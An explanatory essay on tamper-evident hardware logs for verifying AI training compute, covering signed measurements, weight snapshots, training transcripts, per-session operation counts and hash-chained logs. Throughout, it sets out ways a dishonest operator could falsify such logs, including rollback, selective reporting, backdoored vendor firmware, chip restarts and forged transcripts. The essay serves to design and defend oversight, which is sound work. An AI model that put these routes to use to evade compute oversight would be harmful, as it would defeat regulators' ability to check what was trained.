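# Tamper-evident hardware logs for AI compute and safety incidents: device keys, resets and the routes to falsification

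## Why an AI chip would keep a log, and who has to believe it

A hardware log for AI compute is a record that an AI chip makes of its own work and signs with a secret key stored inside the chip. Someone outside the data centre, such as a regulator, an auditor or another government, could use the record to check the chip owner's claims about, for example, how much computing went into training a model or what was running when a safety incident happened. Such logs are still a proposal, though current chips already contain some of the parts they would need.

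Suppose a company has 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-centre chip. The company says that over the past ninety days the cluster mostly served users, meaning that the chips ran a finished model to answer people's requests. A regulator suspects that the company also used the cluster to train a large new model without disclosing it. Both could be right. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes that an H100 performs 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, the cluster can do about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in ninety days. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A training run of that size would take about 13 per cent of the cluster's time at full speed, or roughly a third if training reaches 40 per cent of that speed, which would leave most of the time for serving users.

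The company is the operator in this dispute, which much of the literature calls the "Prover", and the regulator is the verifier. The operator has plenty of ordinary records: bills, chip-hours, network traffic and power draw. But nearly all of them come from systems the operator runs, and a company training on its own machines receives no bill for the computing. Power readings are harder to fake, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that on their own they can't separate AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. Software that classifies workloads by their hardware signature does better, spotting AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. That figure comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. Ansari also finds that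 the EU, US and UK approaches have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

If each chip kept a signed log, the chip would write the entries instead of the operator. The operator could not alter an entry afterwards without invalidating its signature, and the verifier could tell which chip the entry came from.

The regulator still has to establish that no large unreported run took place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how signed "receipts" could do this. The operator accounts for every workload and shows that together they add up to the data centre's full capacity, leaving none for a hidden run. Missing entries therefore matter as much as false ones. In the example, gaps amounting to 13 per cent of capacity could leave enough room for a hidden run.

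Even complete totals may not be enough. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a design overview for verification between hostile states, argues that the split between training and serving users is too coarse to catch covert development, and calls for evidence about individual workloads. No log covers a data centre the verifier does not know about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat hidden sites as a separate problem from unexplained use of known ones.

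Tamper-evident logs are also useful to an honest operator. The conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* presents verifiability as something the operator gains, because it lets them make claims that third parties can check.

### An operator who cheats only if it can get away with it

Shavit calls the operator that the system has to withstand a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography. Such an operator may gain from breaking the rules, but will do so only if it can still appear compliant to the verifier.

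A covert adversary, unlike one who will do anything, can't refuse to hand over the log, because refusal would count against it, as it would in a financial audit. It also can't attack the chip in a way that an inspector would later notice. The hardware therefore has to be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find, but not unbreakable. Ansari argues for the same standard by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for evidence of cheating but can't make it physically impossible.

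A tamper-responsive device also acts when it detects interference. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, an enclosure around the chip detects an intrusion and wipes the secret keys, with an option to blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. Wiping the keys protects future entries from forgery, because the key needed to sign them is gone, but it does less to protect past entries. An operator who would rather have no log than an incriminating one might set off the response on purpose, which is a reason to copy entries off the device early.

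Neither kind of protection stops an operator who no longer cares about being caught, because someone still has to act on what the log shows. Petrie and colleagues discuss terrorist groups that are indifferent to punishment and powerful states that can resist it, and suggest that chips could enforce rules directly in those cases.

### What a log is built from

A hash function computes a short string of fixed length from a file of any size. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string, and with a good hash function there is no practical way to find a second file that gives the same one. An operator can therefore give a verifier the hash of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) while keeping the weights private. If the operator reveals the weights a year later, the verifier recomputes the hash and checks that it matches. Harack, Trager and colleagues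 call such a string a cryptographic commitment in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

The chip uses a secret private key to compute a digital signature for each message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that something with access to the private key signed that exact message. It doesn't show that the message is true, which causes much of the difficulty with hardware logs.

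Firmware is the low-level code that runs a chip, beneath its operating software. In Shavit's proposal the firmware writes the log, so the verifier needs to know which firmware is running. Secure boot, a check at start-up, helps by letting the chip run only firmware signed with an approved key. That key normally belongs to the vendor, the company that designs the chip.

These checks all depend on the root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its secret key and begins the chain of checks. Ansari describes the H100's root of trust as relying on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture.

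Attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity, firmware and mode, which a verifier can request remotely. *Attestation in the age of AI*, from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, recommends it even where a software flaw could make a device misreport its own state. That can only work if the flaw cannot reach the root of trust, the part that measures and signs. Otherwise, the attestation is no more reliable than anything else on the chip.

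### The path of one entry

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic procedure for signed measurements. The chip generates a key pair, ideally in a dedicated security module, and the public key must be shared before any measurement starts. Each log entry then passes through five steps, each of which can fail in a different way.

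1. Measurement. A meter counts clock cycles or some other sign of computing activity, ideally in a protected area of the chip. If someone corrupts the meter, the result is a genuine signature on a wrong number. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but Ansari rates them the weakest basis for a log against a hostile operator, because they are accessible through firmware and Nvidia built them for debugging. Shavit's proposal records a hash of the model weights in the chip's memory instead of a count, and there the danger is timing. An operator who knew when the recording was due could swap in other weights just beforehand, so the firmware has to choose random moments.

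2. Signature. The chip signs the entry, or a hash of it, with its private key. A forger needs either to extract that key or to make the real chip sign an invented entry, through altered firmware or a privileged mode such as debug. The signature checks out either way.

3. Storage. One of Shavit's options keeps the hash on the chip, in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to, while the bulky data goes to the operator's own disks. The risk here is deletion, or rollback, which means returning the storage to an earlier state so that later entries vanish. Every entry that survives is still perfectly genuine.

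4. Export. Shavit's other option has the chip send each signed hash to a server the verifier trusts, and stay frozen until the server acknowledges receipt. This makes later deletion much less useful, but it requires a connection out of the building, which some secure data centres don't allow. Where the operator collects the logs and passes them on, it can leave some out. O'Gara and colleagues warn of this kind of selective reporting, and their remedy is to establish which chips belonged to the cluster in the first place.

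5. Check. The verifier tests each signature against the registered public keys and compares the entries with the operator's account. If the list of keys is missing chips, or includes a key that never belonged to a real chip, the arithmetic can come out right and mean nothing. The verifier can also stop too soon. IETF's *AIR v1* (2026), a draft specification for signed receipts of AI inference, classes a receipt as evidence and not as a verdict: the verifier must still examine the attestation of the hardware behind it.

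Shavit notes that an operator might delay installing the logging firmware until shortly before an inspection. The chip would then look compliant at the inspection but have no log of the preceding months. He suggests making chips attest to the update at an earlier date.

### When the vendor is on the operator's side

Most of these steps depend on the vendor, which designs the meter, signs the firmware and, on current chips, installs the keys at the root of trust.

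Relying on the chip vendor's signature may be tolerable for domestic oversight. A government can already require companies to keep records and punish those it catches breaking the rules. The vendor usually has little to gain from helping one customer deceive the regulator, and a lot to lose, so the regulator can treat the vendor's signature as coming from a third party.

That assumption can fail between rival states. If the operator is a government, or a company acting for one, the vendor may answer to the same government. Shavit raises the possibility that vendor and operator collude on firmware with a backdoor that disables logging. Such firmware would pass every check described so far. Secure boot blocks only code the vendor hasn't signed, so it would accept the firmware, and the attestation would correctly report that the chip was running approved code.

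The verifier can't fully settle the matter by examining the chip. According to Harack and colleagues, verifying the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip is infeasible, and the techniques that might do it would destroy the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique for checking chips during design and fabrication gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Unlike a firmware bug, a flaw planted in the silicon can't be patched after the chip is in use.

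A state that buys foreign chips with a logging mechanism also has reason to ask what else the mechanism collects. Harack and colleagues think it may be extremely difficult to prove that the mechanism has no covert purpose. The vendor needs both sides to trust it, but if they are rival states, neither may trust it fully.

### How the proposal developed

Shavit's 2023 paper combined the main elements into one scheme. Chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights in their memory, operators would keep a transcript of each training run that could explain those snapshots, and governments would track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up an unmonitored stock. He cited a commercial precedent for the firmware part, a similar mechanism that Nvidia had used to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. He also acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds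 of thousands of AI chips, many of them without the security features the scheme requires.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo of August 2024, proposed putting a separate secure processor next to the AI chip to check compliance with agreed rules. The device would be permanently disabled if it detected tampering, and one suggested way to do this was with nanothermite, an incendiary material. The memo claimed that this design would remove the need for chip registries and human inspections, and that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

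By April 2025 Petrie and colleagues had backed away from part of this. They credited the original vision to their co-author David "davidad" Dalrymple, but judged key aspects of it likely infeasible for early versions because it required everyone to trust that the physical protections and the update process were essentially flawless before the technology had been widely used. They concluded that occasional inspections were probably a practical necessity, and inspections need a registry of who owns each device and where it is. Their answer to the vendor problem was an open-source design that all sides could audit, made in a supply chain that all sides could monitor. The companion report *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also addresses the risk of backdoors in the design or manufacture of the added processor. Another companion, *International Security Applications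 of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes a modest fallback if such chips are scarce, which is to use them only for safety evaluations of the finished model and leave the training run unverified.

Estimates of readiness vary with how much the log has to withstand. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as "medium", put it one to five years away, and think it is probably worth trying on existing chips. Ansari, writing in April 2026, still lists on-chip metering as plausible but lacking a working prototype. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

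Some of the newest proposals do without a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues propose devices on the cables between a cluster and the outside world, which would hash everything that goes in or out. Passive optical splitters let each side watch what the other side's equipment sends, so the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar design, in which the verifier receives only signed hashes and the operator keeps the underlying data. Taps at the edge of a data centre make it hard to get the results of a hidden training run out unnoticed, but only if someone also watches the building for other ways out, and they don't directly stop the run itself. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the main drawbacks of on-chip mechanisms, but still think those mechanisms could eventually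 leave the smallest margins of error.

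## What a chip can record about training compute

Baker and colleagues find on-chip logging appealing because a chip has direct access to the code and data it works on, while outside equipment has to infer the work from traces such as power draw. A chip can record its work at many levels of detail, from a count of clock cycles to a copy of everything in its memory. A verifier can generally learn more about training from a more detailed record, but that record also takes more storage and puts more of the operator's secrets at risk.

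At every level, a valid signature shows only that the measurement came from the chip, which is all that O'Gara and colleagues claim for it. Stronger hardware security helps prevent tampering, but even a correct count of operations may not give the verifier the information they need, because it doesn't show what the operations were for.

### Cycles and operations

Clock cycles are the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. Counting them shows how long a chip was running but not how much it computed, because cycles also pass while it waits for data. To estimate operations from cycles, the verifier needs the vendor's figure for how many operations the chip can do per cycle. Baker and colleagues warn that an untrusted vendor might publish false specifications. They suggest comparing new chips with known ones or, for a precise answer, scanning the circuits. A log kept in chip-hours has a similar problem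 if the chip is overclocked, meaning run faster than its rated speed, because each hour then contains more computing than the verifier assumes.

Hardware counters can also count operations. Suppose the counters on the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example are accurate and add up to 5 × 10^25 operations over the ninety days. The regulator knows how busy the cluster was, but can't tell whether 10^25 of those operations trained an undisclosed model.

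Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, describe a developer who claims to spend 80 per cent of its computing on running finished models and 20 per cent on training, while the entire data centre is working on one large training run. Every counter in the data centre could be accurate even though the claim is false. An operator could also report successive stages of one training run as separate, unrelated runs. O'Gara and colleagues add that operators might spread a run over several data centres or cloud providers, so that no single set of logs contains the total.

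### Power, kernels and network traffic

A prototype of the scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe relies on power readings, which are hard to fake. But average power is a poor measure of computing. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) ran large matrix multiplications at four levels of numerical precision on an Nvidia workstation card. The card drew 300 watts, its limit, each time, but its speed ranged from 118 to 484 trillion operations per second. A task that mostly moved data through memory also drew 300 watts. An accurate reading of 300 watts can therefore correspond to amounts of computing that differ by a factor of four or more. Readings taken many times a second might help distinguish some of these tasks, but power is probably most useful as a cross-check on other measurements.

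A log of kernels comes closer to what the verifier wants. A kernel is a small program, such as one that multiplies two matrices, that the host (the ordinary computer controlling an AI chip) sends to the chip to run. The log would list these operations in order, but an untrustworthy chip could do something other than what the kernel specifies. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a separate secure processor recompute a random part of each result and compare it with the chip's output. Baker and colleagues point out that a compromised host could also send instructions to a trustworthy chip without logging them.

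Even a complete and accurate kernel log from one chip may not distinguish a huge training run from a small one, because both can look like ordinary matrix multiplication. To see that thousands of chips are training one model, the verifier needs to know how the chips combine their results, which is visible in the traffic between them. During training, chips regularly pool their updates through an operation called all-reduce, which combines values from many chips and gives each chip the result.

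There is far too much traffic to keep. Baker and colleagues estimate that recording all of it at one measuring point would fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so a log would have to sample at random or process the data as it passes. Encryption may hide the contents. An operator can also disguise what leaves the cluster, for example by encoding the weights of a forbidden model in output that looks harmless, and a log could record that output accurately without revealing the weights. Baker and colleagues conclude that the verifier also needs evidence of activity inside the cluster.

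### Weight snapshots

Memory contents are the most direct evidence of training, because they include the model itself. A large model has too many weights to fit on one chip, so developers split them into pieces, called shards, and put one on each chip. Training updates every shard after each step. Any chip taking part in a run therefore holds an up-to-date piece of the model, and Shavit proposes that it record this piece now and then:

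1. In each clock cycle there is a tiny chance that the firmware will interrupt the chip and briefly freeze it, so the operator can't predict the moment.

2. The chip copies the region of memory that holds the weights to its host, which saves the copy in the operator's own storage.

3. The firmware computes a hash of the same region. It can borrow the AI chip's processing power for this, which keeps the cost low.

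4. The chip stores the hash in its own protected memory, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.

5. Months later, perhaps, the verifier asks the operator for the weights that match the hash. The operator then has to explain how training produced them.

Shavit assumes in his calculations that each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average. At that rate about 5 per cent of chips would have no snapshot after thirty days, which matters little in a run that uses thousands of chips. A bigger problem is that a chip has to pause to take a snapshot. Across 10,000 chips there would be a snapshot about every 86 seconds, and if the chips are training in step, all the others may have to wait for the one that has stopped. Shavit expects operators to accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more easily than one of 20 per cent.

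A snapshot can't reveal training that took place after it. If the rules forbid runs above a threshold number of operations, a snapshot from before that threshold doesn't prove a violation, since the operator could have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers runs that reach at least twice the threshold, which leaves time for a snapshot after the model has crossed it. A verifier who wants to catch smaller violations can set the threshold lower.

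The firmware also has to find the weights, which different training programs put in different parts of memory. An authentic hash of the wrong part doesn't help the verifier. One solution is to log whichever region the operator claims holds the weights, together with a copy of the compiled program running on the chip. The verifier can later match that program to the operator's source code and work out where it actually kept the weights. Operators may well refuse to show their source code, in which case the check has to run confidentially. Alternatively, a server the verifier trusts could inspect and sign each program in advance, and the firmware would run only signed programs. Apple controls what runs on iPhones in a similar way. Shavit describes the signing option as more invasive.

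Shavit finds it harder to deal with work that isn't AI. Data-centre chips also run climate models and other scientific software, which have no model weights to record, and he sees no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish such a job from neural-network training. All chips could save occasional snapshots of memory and code, but this only helps if the verifier can later identify reliably which ones came from training. Until that is possible, he accepts that some chips will have to be exempt from logging. This is a large concession, because the guarantee then covers only the chips that the operator allows the verifier to monitor, and the verifier has to press for a growing share of them over time.

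Serving users is an easier case, because a chip running a finished model also has the model's weights in memory. In the example of the 10,000 H100s, snapshots from the chips serving users should match the model the company says it was serving.

### From a snapshot to a training run

A shard is a list of millions or billions of numbers. It doesn't show how big the rest of the model is or how long it had been training, so a verifier can learn almost nothing from it alone. It is still useful because the starting point, the sequence of data and the settings determine those numbers almost completely, and the same numbers are very unlikely to arise in any other way.

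Shavit therefore requires operators to keep a training transcript for each run. It contains the settings, including the random seed, the training data in the order used, and full copies of the model saved at intervals, called checkpoints. For each logged snapshot, the operator must produce a transcript that leads to it. Once the verifier accepts a transcript, it can work out how much computing the run used, check the data, or test the resulting model.

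The obvious test is to repeat the training and see whether the same weights come out. That would cost as much as the original run, and small hardware-level variations would make the two runs drift apart anyway. Shavit borrows a shortcut called proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues devised for proving ownership of a model. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, W_i and W_{i+k}, that are k training steps apart. It starts from W_i, trains for k steps on the recorded data and gets its own version, W′_{i+k}. The segment passes if

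‖W_{i+k} − W′_{i+k}‖₂ < ε,

that is, if the distance between the recorded and recomputed weights is below a small tolerance that allows for hardware noise.

Later researchers published forged transcripts that passed the original proof-of-learning test, and forgery is even harder to prevent in Shavit's setting. Proof-of-learning was meant to stop an outsider who has the finished model and the training data but doesn't know the order in which training used the data. In Shavit's setting, a dishonest operator has the true transcript to work from and might be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training itself to hide a forbidden run.

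Shavit calls the protocol he needs "proof-of-training-transcript" and defines it by two running times. The verifier's check must finish within time J and accept a true transcript with high probability. A forger who spends less than time F producing a substantially different transcript must have at most a set probability of success. The aim is to make F so large that cheating isn't worth it. Nobody had such a protocol when Shavit wrote, and he left finding a provably secure one to future work.

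He does suggest ways to make forgery harder:

- An operator might report one long run as many short ones, each claiming to start where the last one ended. To prevent this, the rules can require every run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed, which the verifier can check.

- The chip could log a hash of the settings and training data before the run starts. The operator doesn't yet know what weights a future snapshot will catch, so it can't prepare a false history that leads to them. This doesn't extend easily to online reinforcement learning, where the model's own behaviour generates the training data as it goes.

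- The verifier can keep some of its tests secret. The operator has to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face, and may decide that the risk is too great.

The transcripts contain much of what a developer most wants to keep secret. Shavit proposes that the operator first give the verifier only hashes of them. The files themselves would go to a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster would run the tests and report the results. Each checkpoint may take up terabytes, and the operator has to keep transcripts for small runs as well as large ones, because without a transcript the verifier can't tell which kind of run a shard came from.

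The snapshot is good evidence that a chip held certain weights, as long as the firmware hashed the right memory. The evidence for how much computing produced those weights is weaker, because it depends on tests that a well-resourced forger might be able to beat.

### Counting operations across many chips

Petrie and Aarne instead attach a running count to data as it moves between chips, so that any result carries a record of the computing that could have contributed to it. This method doesn't require anyone to reconstruct a training run.

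Their design puts a secure component, which they call an interlock, on the path that all data must take into and out of the chip. It needs a count of the operations its own chip has done since it was switched on, whether from hardware counters, from the kernels or from an estimate based on power. The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator switches each chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then on again.

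2. The interlock creates a new session number for its chip and sets that session's count to zero.

3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock puts its whole log in front of the data as a prefix. The log lists every session that has contributed so far, with a separate count for each.

4. The receiving interlock reads the prefix and adds any sessions missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same session, it keeps the higher count.

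To see why the counts have to stay separate, suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back.

| Event | With a single tally | With one count per session |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
| B receives the result and does 1,000 more | B has 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000; B 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A adds 3,000 to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000; B 1,000; total 3,000 |

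The single tally counts A's work twice. Chips exchange results constantly during training, so the error would soon be much larger than the true figure. Keeping the higher count also makes late messages harmless. If the log already shows 2,500 for A and an old message arrives giving 2,000, the log stays at 2,500.

A chip sending a long stream of data may do more operations after the prefix has gone out but before the stream ends. The interlock therefore adds an allowance to its count in advance and halts the stream if the chip exceeds that allowance. This slightly overstates the count, but the error doesn't build up, because other chips keep the maximum value instead of adding the values.

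The result is the number of operations that could have influenced a piece of data, which isn't quite the same as the computing used to develop a model. It can be too high, because a chip that has served users all week carries those operations into its next job unless the operator restarts it. It can also be too low, because it leaves out work that never leads to a message, such as the failed attempts at generating synthetic reasoning for training that Petrie and Aarne mention. If several chips generate a hundred solutions to a problem and only the best one is sent on, the total may omit the work on the other ninety-nine if they came from chips that sent nothing.

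Outside data is a more serious loophole. A training run needs data from outside the cluster, and the operator could use this data to bring in the results of earlier computing. Suppose the operator trains a model with 10^26 operations, saves the weights, restarts all the chips and loads the weights back in, disguised as training data. The restart resets every session count to zero. Each interlock's count since the restart would be accurate, but the log would leave out most of the computing used to train the model.

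To close this gap, the interlock hashes all incoming data and records the hash and the amount in the log. An auditor can later confirm that they inspected data with that hash and found it to be of human origin, perhaps by sampling it and checking the sources. If that is too slow or intrusive, the rule can instead require that data existed for some time before use, which an auditor or an entry in a public blockchain could establish. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 by repeated restarts would take at least 30 months. Delays of only a few seconds might be enough to hinder an operator who wants to link simultaneous runs. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely, as long as the log keeps a running total.

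The main advantage of this method is that its log is small. A session number takes 16 bytes and a count 12, so a log covering a million sources comes to about 30 MB, compared with the gigabytes that chips typically send each other. For 10,000 chips it would be about 280 KB. A full record of operations is much larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate ten kernels per second per chip and 1 KB to describe each, which makes 10 KB per second for one chip and 1 GB per second for 100,000. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would produce nearly 800 terabytes over ninety days. That may be feasible to store if spread over the whole cluster, but no single interlock could hold it all.

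The saving comes from discarding nearly everything except the total number of operations. A verifier needs another kind of record to learn what the operations did or whether the model passed a safety test.

### Workload certificates

In a RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues propose that chips sign a certificate for each workload, stating how they produced the result. A certificate might confirm that a given model came from particular code and data, or that a particular model wrote a given text.

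The process starts when the operator loads a job and declares whether it is for training or serving users, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The declaration identifies where the weights are, but the operator may lie. If the chip signed the declaration without checking it, an authentic certificate could contain false information.

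So the system software has to check the declaration against the code and data as the job runs. In training, the real weights should take part in all-reduce operations and be the cluster's main output at the end. The software can't simply treat whatever goes in as the training data and whatever comes out as the model, since either could be hidden in something else, and a cluster can generate its own training data without any coming in. The software could do the checks itself during the job, or sign a log of the relevant data so that they can be done later, on a trusted cluster or in a protected environment on the chips that keeps the data confidential. It could also run safety evaluations and certify the results.

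A cluster might also mix compliant and non-compliant chips. The non-compliant chips could exchange data without logging it while the others kept issuing valid certificates. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip verify that its neighbours run the required software, or that the cluster's main processor list every chip's identity in the certificate so that the verifier can spot added or missing chips. To stop operators from discarding unwelcome certificates, chips could keep a protected count of the certificates they issue, and the verifier could check whether the certified chip-hours add up to the cluster's total.

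Simpler versions already exist. Petrie and Aarne describe work by the company EQTY Lab, in which security keys built into the processors sign a record of the software loaded at the start and a temporary key, which then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can confirm that a job ran as the operator claims. But the operator doesn't have to use this software for every job, so the logs can't rule out other jobs. Baker and colleagues would use secure boot to make certificates compulsory. Their whole scheme depends on identifying models and data that an operator has deliberately obscured, which they list as an open research problem.

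### Checking the arithmetic

A kernel log or a certificate is also wrong if the chip's arithmetic is wrong, which can happen without any cheating. Alpay and Başaran cite studies of large fleets in which about one processor core in a thousand returned incorrect results without raising an error. In their 2026 paper, they attach a hash of the supporting evidence to every reported measurement. For matrix multiplications, that evidence includes a check that the answer is right.

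The check is an old one, devised by Rūsiņš Freivalds. Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. To test a claimed product C, the verifier picks a random list of n numbers, x, and compares A(Bx) with Cx. If C is AB, the two are equal apart from rounding. This takes only about 3n² multiplications, because the verifier never multiplies one matrix by another. A wrong C passes a single test with a probability of at most 1/2, and k independent tests with a probability of at most 2^−k. Alpay and Başaran use eight tests, so a wrong C passes them all with a probability of at most 0.39 per cent. For matrices with 8,192 rows, the eight tests need about 0.3 per cent as many multiplications as the product itself.

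Chips round their results, so even a correct product shows a small discrepancy. Alpay and Başaran measured the largest discrepancy among correct products on each device and set the tolerance at three times that. When they flipped a single bit in a correct product, the discrepancy rose to 2.0 × 10^−3, above the tolerance of 6.1 × 10^−4, so the check rejected it. The error bound doesn't cover mistakes smaller than the tolerance. On an Nvidia H200, someone could therefore alter about 0.1 per cent of the output at 16-bit precision, or 0.5 per cent at 8-bit, without detection.

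The bound also assumes that whoever produced C didn't know x in advance, which is a problem for a record that publishes its random numbers so that anyone can repeat the test. Alpay and Başaran showed that a forger who knew x could change a product by half its size and still pass. Comparing the result with other devices didn't help if the forger altered all of them in the same way. Four matching devices all passed the false result. They fix this by computing x from a hash of C. Any change to C then changes the test, and the same forgery failed on all four devices.

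The check is of fairly limited use in a log of training compute. It establishes that C is the product of A and B, but not that this particular chip computed it, or when, or what else the chip computed that day. It also doesn't work for speed, which is closer to what a compute log has to measure. Alpay and Başaran used an H200 to reconstruct the record of a card that was no longer available. They recovered all 20 of its rounding measurements and all 8 of its results on whether repeated runs agree, but none of its 8 speed measurements, because those depended on the original card. They assume that nobody has physically tampered with the machine that makes the record, and leave that problem to a hardware root of trust.

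## How entries are chained, signed and protected from deletion

Signing each entry separately doesn't stop an operator from discarding one. If the operator discards one of 40,000 entries, the other 39,999 will still verify, so the log needs a way to tie its entries together.

An operator can falsify a log in roughly four ways: by editing an old entry, cutting off the end of the log, showing different versions to different verifiers, or keeping the chip from writing an entry at all. Computer scientists developed most of the defences for ordinary computer logs, long before anyone proposed logs for AI chips. These defences work well against editing. Detecting a shortened log or conflicting versions also requires special hardware or an outside party, and cryptography alone can't reveal an event that the chip never logged.

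### The chain

There is no agreed format for a compute log. A plausible entry might take up 200 bytes:

| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 8 | Puts entries in order and shows gaps |
| Chip identity | 16 | Says which chip wrote the entry |
| Log generation | 2 | Separates the log from earlier ones that ended in an authorised reset |
| Entry type | 2 | Distinguishes a measurement from, say, a restart |
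| Restart count | 4 | Orders entries written before and after a restart |
| Clock ticks since restart | 8 | Gives the time within one period of operation |
| Hash of the firmware | 32 | Identifies the code that wrote the entry |
| Measurement | 32 | Holds a count of operations or the hash of a weight snapshot |
| Previous chain hash | 32 | Links the entry to everything before it |
| Signature | 64 | Ties the entry to the chip's key |

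A chip that logs one entry a minute produces 525,600 entries a year, or about 105 MB. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would produce about 1 TB a year.

For each new entry, the chip computes a chain hash:

h_n = H(h_(n−1) || entry_n)

Here H is the hash function, || joins two strings end to end, and entry_n is everything in the new entry except the link and the signature. The chip then signs h_n. Since h_n depends on h_(n−1), which depends on h_(n−2), and so on, this one signature covers the whole log up to that point. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* used a similar chain to protect the logs of computers that an attacker might later take over.

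If the operator changes entry 1,000 in a log of 5,000, the hash h_1000 and every hash after it also change. The hash function is public, so the operator can recompute them all, but it can't sign the results. The chain also exposes the removal of an entry from the middle, because the next entry's hash was computed from the removed entry's hash.

If someone deletes every entry after the 4,900th, the remaining entries still form a valid chain, ending in a hash that the chip signed.

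Long chains are also slow to check. To confirm that an old entry belongs to the log, the verifier has to follow the chain from that entry to the latest signed hash. Crosby and Wallach say in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that this might take 800 MB of data for a random entry in a log of 80 million. Their 2009 design needs 3 KB.

### Hash trees and log heads

Crosby and Wallach arrange the entries in a hash tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses essentially the same structure. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the root as follows:

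- For one entry: root = H(0x00 || entry)
- For n entries: root = H(0x01 || root of the first k entries || root of the rest)

where k is the largest power of two smaller than n. With seven entries, k is 4, so the root combines a hash of the first four entries with a hash of the last three. The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes inside the tree as an entry.

The chip signs the root together with the number of entries to produce the log head. The operator can use an inclusion proof to show that a particular entry is in the log without handing over the rest. For the fourth of seven entries, it sends the entry and three hashes: one for the third entry, one for the first two together and one for the last three together. The verifier hashes the fourth entry and combines the result with each of the three in turn. If this produces the root in the signed head, the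 entry is in the log.

Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A year's log has slightly more than 2^19 entries, so a proof needs at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A regulator could check the entry for a single minute without downloading the other 105 MB.

A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log begins with all of an earlier one. Say the verifier received one head when the log had three entries and another when it had seven. The operator sends four hashes, covering the third entry, the fourth entry, the first two together and the last three together. The verifier rebuilds the old root from the hashes covering the first three entries, and the new root from all four hashes. If both match the heads it received, the first three entries are unchanged. Laurie and colleagues put the maximum at ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of n entries, which is 21 hashes,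 or 672 bytes, for the year's log. IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), a draft specification, uses the same two types of proof.

These protections require little computation. Crosby and Wallach processed 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, and 10,500 when they moved the signing elsewhere. Signing was evidently the slow part, though its speed hardly matters at one entry a minute. A chip that logs thousands of events per second could reduce the load by signing only an occasional head.

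Trees also let the operator delete old entries under agreed rules. Crosby and Wallach attach attributes to the entries and combine those attributes up the tree. The operator can then prove that it deleted only the kinds of entry the rules allow it to delete, such as routine readings past a certain age.

A consistency proof doesn't protect entries added after the verifier last collected a head. If the verifier collects one head a year, the operator can have most of a year of entries that nobody outside has a record of. Crosby and Wallach say that a log isn't tamper-evident if its operator knows that new entries won't be audited.

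### Keys that change with every entry

An operator who extracts a chip's signing key can forge entries from then on. If the chip has used the same key all along, the operator can also rewrite the previous three years. Schneier and Kelsey prevent this by changing the key after each entry:

1. Before the log starts, the machine agrees a secret starting key, A_0, with a trusted machine elsewhere.

2. When it writes entry j, the machine uses the current key, A_j, to compute a checksum of the chain hash. Nobody can produce or check this value without A_j.

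3. It computes the next key, A_(j+1) = H("Increment Hash", A_j), and erases A_j.

Because it isn't practical to run a hash function backwards, an attacker who takes over after entry 5,000 finds the key for the next entry but can't work out any of the earlier ones. The trusted machine kept A_0, so it can calculate every key in order and check the whole log.

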